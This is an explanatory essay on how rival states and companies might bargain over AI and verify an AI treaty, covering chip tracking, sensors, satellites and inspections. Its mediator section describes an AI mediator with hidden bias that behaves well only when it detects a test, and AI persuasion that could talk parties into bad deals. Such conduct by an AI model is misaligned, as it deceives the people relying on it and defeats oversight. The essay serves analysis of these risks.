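The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5, so both refuse the toss. Under the commitment, each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve", and both then do what they agreed to do for that pair of answers. If both write "dare", they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2.

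The other improvements come from a move that one player would never normally make, because it gives the other player 8 and brings nothing in return. If the player who gets the 8 pays back 3, the scores are 5 and 3. Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to change their choices. Someone who was sure of getting 5 still expects 5, and loses much less if that is wrong.

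Rivals could do something similar with a simulated war. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes AI systems that, when talks fail, run a simulation instead of fighting and honour the result. A would win 60 per cent of the simulations, so it could expect 60 instead of the 50 it would expect from fighting, and B could expect 40 instead of 30.

Another version gives an AI delegate a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what its principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned. A blackmailer could then threaten to burn money instead of threatening to hurt the principal. The delegate has to be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one, or the blackmailer has no reason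 to switch.

A party could still have good reasons to decline. A realistic simulation would need details of each side's forces, which neither would want to hand over. Whoever lost the simulated war would also get nothing, but would still have an army. B could expect 30 from a real war and A could expect 50, so either would rather fight than accept defeat in a simulation. Both would have to bind themselves beforehand to accept the result, and rivals often can't. DiGiovanni is writing about future AI systems that can make commitments others can check, for example by creating successors that must follow published instructions. The same ability could make things worse, because two systems might each bind themselves to demanding 60 per cent before seeing that the other had done so.

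A party might also fear that its rival will bargain harder once failing to agree does less harm. If B would have conceded 60 to avoid a real war, it may hold out for a better deal when the alternative is only a simulation. A could join on condition that B demands no more than it would have without the scheme. A may be able to check this if B is a computer program whose instructions A can read, but it is much harder to know what a government would have demanded.

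The parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which renews the dispute over who gains more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that propose a better outcome for everyone when talks fail. DiGiovanni describes conditions under which every party would choose such a program, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the parties must commit independently, be able to check how each other's programs would have behaved in other situations, and not expect punishment for joining from a rival that stays out. States that distrust each other would struggle to meet the last two conditions.

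### Who built the mediator?

An AI mediator could favour one side without either side noticing. If it always proposes 66 for A when it could have proposed 54, B gets 12 less but still does better than by fighting, so B has no obvious reason to complain. B will be more suspicious if the mediator comes from A's country, as China was suspicious of Nvidia's chips. If each side brings its own mediator, the two sides may again have to choose between 54 and 66.

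AI makes it easier to check a mediator for bias. B could give a copy of the mediator thousands of invented disputes, then the same disputes with the two sides' names swapped. If the mediator is neutral, its proposals should swap too. Nobody can test a human mediator this way. But an AI mediator with a hidden bias might recognise A from other details, or behave well only when it detects a test, which is also a worry with AI inspectors.

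People also might not trust an AI's proposals as readily as Americans trusted Gorbachev's disarmament plan when they thought neutral analysts had written it. They might assume the AI represents the company or country that built it.

A mediator that people trust could be too persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A mediator with this skill could talk an overconfident litigant into a sensible settlement, or talk someone with a strong case into a bad one. Either would raise the settlement rate, so the rate would be a poor measure of whether the mediator was helping. A party that expects to be out-argued has good reason to decline mediation, or to have people who took no part in the conversation review any proposal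 before it accepts.

Forethought suggests building trust in an AI arbitrator by running it alongside a human one, with only the human's ruling counting. Companies with hundreds of similar disputes could compare the two sets of rulings before relying on the AI, but two states with a single border dispute would have much less to compare.

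## Checking an AI treaty between rivals

An AI mediator might help the United States and China agree to limit AI, but each country would still have to check that the other was keeping the agreement. They have no such treaty yet, so the best evidence on whether one could work comes from draft agreements, laboratory tests, early talks between the two governments and the history of arms control.

### What a treaty might limit

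*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until someone knew how to do it safely. The treaty would ban anyone from training a model, which means building it from data, with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Members would also ban research that brought such an AI closer or made the treaty harder to check.

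A treaty could also limit deployment, meaning how people use finished models. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a firm that builds checking equipment, gives the example of requiring a company to show that the model it uses for its own research has passed certain tests.

| What the treaty limits | Example | What the other side needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Where the chips are and what they are computing |
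| Research | No work on certain training methods | What researchers are doing and which experiments they run |
| Deployment | Companies may run only models that have passed agreed tests | Whether the model in use is the one that passed |

A cap on training is probably the easiest of these to check, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

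Research is much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on it and considers how much computing power experiments need. An experiment that uses a whole data centre leaves records, but two researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. The draft treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect that kind of work.

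Checking some limits on deployment would require a close look at secret models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests, for example, that rivals might agree to keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. An inspector could hardly confirm that a rival was doing this without studying how its model works.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work on a country's chips is what the owner says it is and that the country isn't doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They describe six layers of checks, and think a full version of any one layer could be enough to confirm both.

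| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work | Some versions are common, but others pose unsolved problems and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Owners could add them to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
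| Sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, but effectiveness depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but staff may lie successfully |
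| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | In use already, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a cheat. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent, and with six such layers it would be 74 per cent. But they may not be independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence will defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

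Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, sort verification methods into three approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight presumably includes inspectors and auditors, while infrastructure means checks built into chips and data centres. Lawfare describes a kind of proof in which a company runs an agreed program on its private data and its rival can confirm the result without seeing the data. Shih and colleagues give no timetable, but say that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

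Sensors have improved. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around the power supply of a GPU, the type of chip that trains AI, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned to recognise permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

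The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is very few for one chip, but with the same error rate on each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also has to learn from a recording of only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while the inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can later miss that kind of training without any sign that something is wrong. The Norwegian and British inspectors had a similar problem with warheads, since they needed one they knew was genuine.

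A government would also invent better disguises than a single researcher did. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes ways to be confident that chips supposedly running only finished models are not training new ones. One is to account for more than 95 per cent of what the chips compute, and another is to wipe their memory every few minutes. No known demonstration meets either standard. Amodo is testing network taps on a single rack of chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the failures.

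Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and find that existing hardware is good enough to check some agreements. But many of the most ambitious proposals would need years of development.

### What outsiders can see

A country can look for a rival's data centres by satellite without asking permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how well this works for data centres of different sizes, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

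| Number of H100s | Power | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A data centre with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on a building this small stands out. A program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of these data centres weren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule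 out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records could help check compliance, but the rival's own power companies hold them. The records would also probably not reveal a data centre with 100 chips, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power.

These sizes matter because a small data centre can do a large training run given enough time. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100 chips would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than ten months. A cheat could break the treaty with chips that fit in a shipping container, so the draft starts monitoring at the equivalent of only 16 H100s.

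No satellite could enforce such a low limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. This should work for new chips, but countries already own many old ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

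### What inspectors would see

Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, but this would put more secrets at risk than inspecting a missile base. An inspector can't leave a base with a missile, but anyone who copies the file containing a trained model has the whole model. Inspectors might also learn which training methods a company has discovered, what the armed forces use its models for, and where to aim a cyberattack. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

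An AI treaty also looks hard to check under Vaynman and Volpe's (2023) argument about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes. The same chips can train a chatbot or a system for choosing military targets. Companies and armies use AI in so many activities that an inspection close enough to distinguish civilian from military use would expose many unrelated secrets.

Dual use matters less, however, if a treaty bans every training run above a certain size, because inspectors then only have to measure the run and don't need to know its purpose. But this cap would also stop large civilian projects, so both sides would give up more than under a ban on military models alone. Checking that narrower ban would require much more intrusive inspections.

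### Better algorithms squeeze a deal from both sides

In the earlier arms deal example, A needed at least a 25 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat, and B could accept inspections that raised A's chance of winning a fight by up to 12 percentage points. Those figures assumed that a secret attempt had a 20 per cent chance of working. Under a cap on AI training, this chance will rise as algorithms improve, because a hidden data centre will need less time or fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

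| Chance that a secret attempt works | Detection rate A needs | Largest rise in A's chance of winning that B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 12 points |
| 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 7 points |
| 40 per cent | 83 per cent | 2 points |

The required detection rate rises because cheating becomes more tempting. B's tolerance for inspections falls because B could do better by expelling the inspectors and racing. Satellites become less useful because the data centres that matter are getting smaller. The numbers depend on the invented costs and prizes in the example, but all three changes make a deal harder.

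There is good evidence that algorithms are improving quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He also disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. On the assumptions above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten months, and a data centre with that many chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably find.

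The day after Kaplan's article appeared, a commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another user replied that Kaplan had described most of the year's models, so the most powerful ones may have used more computation. This is fair, but the figures are still awkward for two of the four proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Those two would ban only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so they would have allowed most of Anthropic's models of 2026.

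A treaty could lower its cap every year. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds a year, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and the smallest hidden data centre worth worrying about would shrink from 10,000 chips to 100. The treaty could also ban research into better algorithms, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but that ban would be the hardest part to check.

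Controlling chips would still help. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for their experiments as well as for the final training run. A party that cheated and had 100 chips might be able to repeat a known method but would struggle to discover a new one.

### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but argue that more physical access can often make up for this. Inspectors could visit data centres straight away, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any.

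Inspectors could also make large training runs harder, without seeing any code, by limiting the cables between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups, so that each group could run a finished model but couldn't easily join a large training run.

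Physical access can raise the chance of catching a cheat, but rivals have often refused it. The Soviet Union turned down "anytime, anywhere" inspections of its missile sites, the United States rejected visits to its drug factories, and Russia stopped the New START inspections. Each government said, or had good reason to think, that visitors might learn too much, although some also had other motives.

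Rivals accepted inspections in 1987 partly because the X-ray scanner at the factory gate limited what inspectors could see. Physical access can replace technology that detects cheating much more easily than technology that protects the inspected side's secrets, because an inspector who takes the place of a protective device will probably see what it was meant to hide. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want to cooperate, and their argument is much weaker without that assumption. Their most promising suggestion is restricting cables, which, like the scanner, would reveal very little.

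Rivals could also agree to switch the chips off. An inspector can confirm that nothing is running in a data centre without learning what used to run there, though the owner would want to remove any stored models first. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let countries turn the data centres back on. A pause can therefore be checked even with immature technology, but it would be extremely expensive, because countries would lose the AI they already use along with the AI they are trying to prevent.

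*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two less drastic arrangements. Inspectors could let data centres run finished models but not train any, or allow some training within agreed limits. The second would leave countries with more of AI's benefits but is arguably harder to check.

### What the governments have done

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the talks made no meaningful progress, and that foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. Washington had not issued a matching statement when the US-based Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

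By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the US and Chinese leaders, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

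Like the hotline of 1963, this alert system would be cheap and would not need inspectors. But a government that reports an incident may have to admit that it has lost control of a model or that its networks have been hacked, so it might prefer to say nothing. China's record of not answering hotlines is also discouraging. The system is most likely to work when the danger threatens both countries and the one reporting it needs help.

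Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that promise. Neither government has announced a limit that the other could check.

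MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US-China dialogue on AI should, for now, stick to exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and should avoid export controls and anything that resembles an arms treaty. The American think tank IFP wants the same dialogue to start preparing ways to verify an agreement. A dialogue limited to technical advice is more likely to survive a quarrel between the two governments, but it won't produce tested verification equipment if they later decide they want a treaty.

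The two countries would also disagree about terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A simple freeze would do that while American companies are ahead, just as a freeze on missiles in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling, presumably of its AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat would make refusal worse for China, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that the real purpose of a treaty was to hold their country back.

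American politicians who support limits on AI risk looking as if they are helping China. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that there is a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Two months later, he spoke of joint guardrails. A president can apparently take both positions, but a senator who has told voters that a slowdown is a Chinese plot will find it awkward to ratify a treaty that requires one.

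On 9 November, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The agreement has no inspectors, deadlines or common limits on risk, so the fear of exposing secrets can't easily explain why they stayed out. They may have thought they would gain nothing by signing.

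### Rival companies

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" (deliberately control the speed of) the development of AI that does AI research. IFP reports that they wanted this done through international coordination, and Amodo says the signatories included leading figures from all the major developers. They asked for tools that would make an agreement possible, but their employers had not agreed to slow down.

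In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The main measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, as a cap on computing operations would.

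Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity. It doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

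The measure would also be more intrusive than a cap on operations. An inspector can estimate operations from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but measuring perplexity requires testing the secret model itself. Even publishing the results can help a rival. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. OpenAI published them anyway, and Anthropic responded with its own. Both companies evidently thought the benefit was worth this small loss of secrecy, although neither has let the other check its numbers.

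Another proposal would limit how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much computing power goes to research, safety work and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share it spends on making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They think companies could cheat an ordinary audit, but stronger checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Moving chips to serving customers would bring in revenue, so slowing down this way should cost a company less than switching the chips off.

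Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the company's use of computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But companies have failed to agree on smaller steps. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not. Customers can already use those models, so secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the failure, though thorough tests can require special access.

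American companies have an advantage over states because a government could hold them to an agreement, but the law may also punish them for making one. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

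Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against signing anything. A law requiring every domestic developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, but it would not bind developers in China.

### Which obstacles are technical?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. If lack of confidence is the main obstacle, better verification equipment should make a treaty much more likely. But *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found no clear consensus on how far tested, ready-to-use equipment would change political decisions.

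Several obstacles are technical. Nobody knows how to find a well-hidden data centre with 1,000 chips, or how to prove to a hostile government that a monitoring device has no secret functions. Other obstacles, such as China's refusal to accept second place and the American antitrust laws, would remain even if engineers solved these problems.

At the moment the political obstacles seem to matter more. The United States and China could agree to limit the number of very large data centres, say those above 100 megawatts, and check each other mostly by satellite, without having to admit inspectors. If they refused even this, the danger of exposing secrets couldn't be the reason, and the difficulty of catching cheats would be a weak excuse. A refusal still wouldn't prove that the obstacle was political, because they might reasonably reject the limit as useless if smaller data centres could do the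 same work. Kaplan's figures strengthen that objection.

A joint trial would better test what worries the two governments. American and Chinese engineers could build a monitoring device together, install it in a data centre that contained no secrets, and let both sides try to break it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. A government that mainly fears leaks or cheating has good reason to take part, since the trial would show whether the device could prevent them. A government that just wants to stay ahead or catch up has less reason to help, because a working device would remove its excuse for refusing verification.

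Governments could also test inspections at home. If the United States wants to put cameras and network taps in Chinese data centres, it could first ask American companies to accept the same equipment. Their objections would show which checks reveal too much, and engineers could try to narrow those checks. If the companies accepted the equipment and the US government still wouldn't offer China the same access to American data centres, the remaining obstacle would probably be political.
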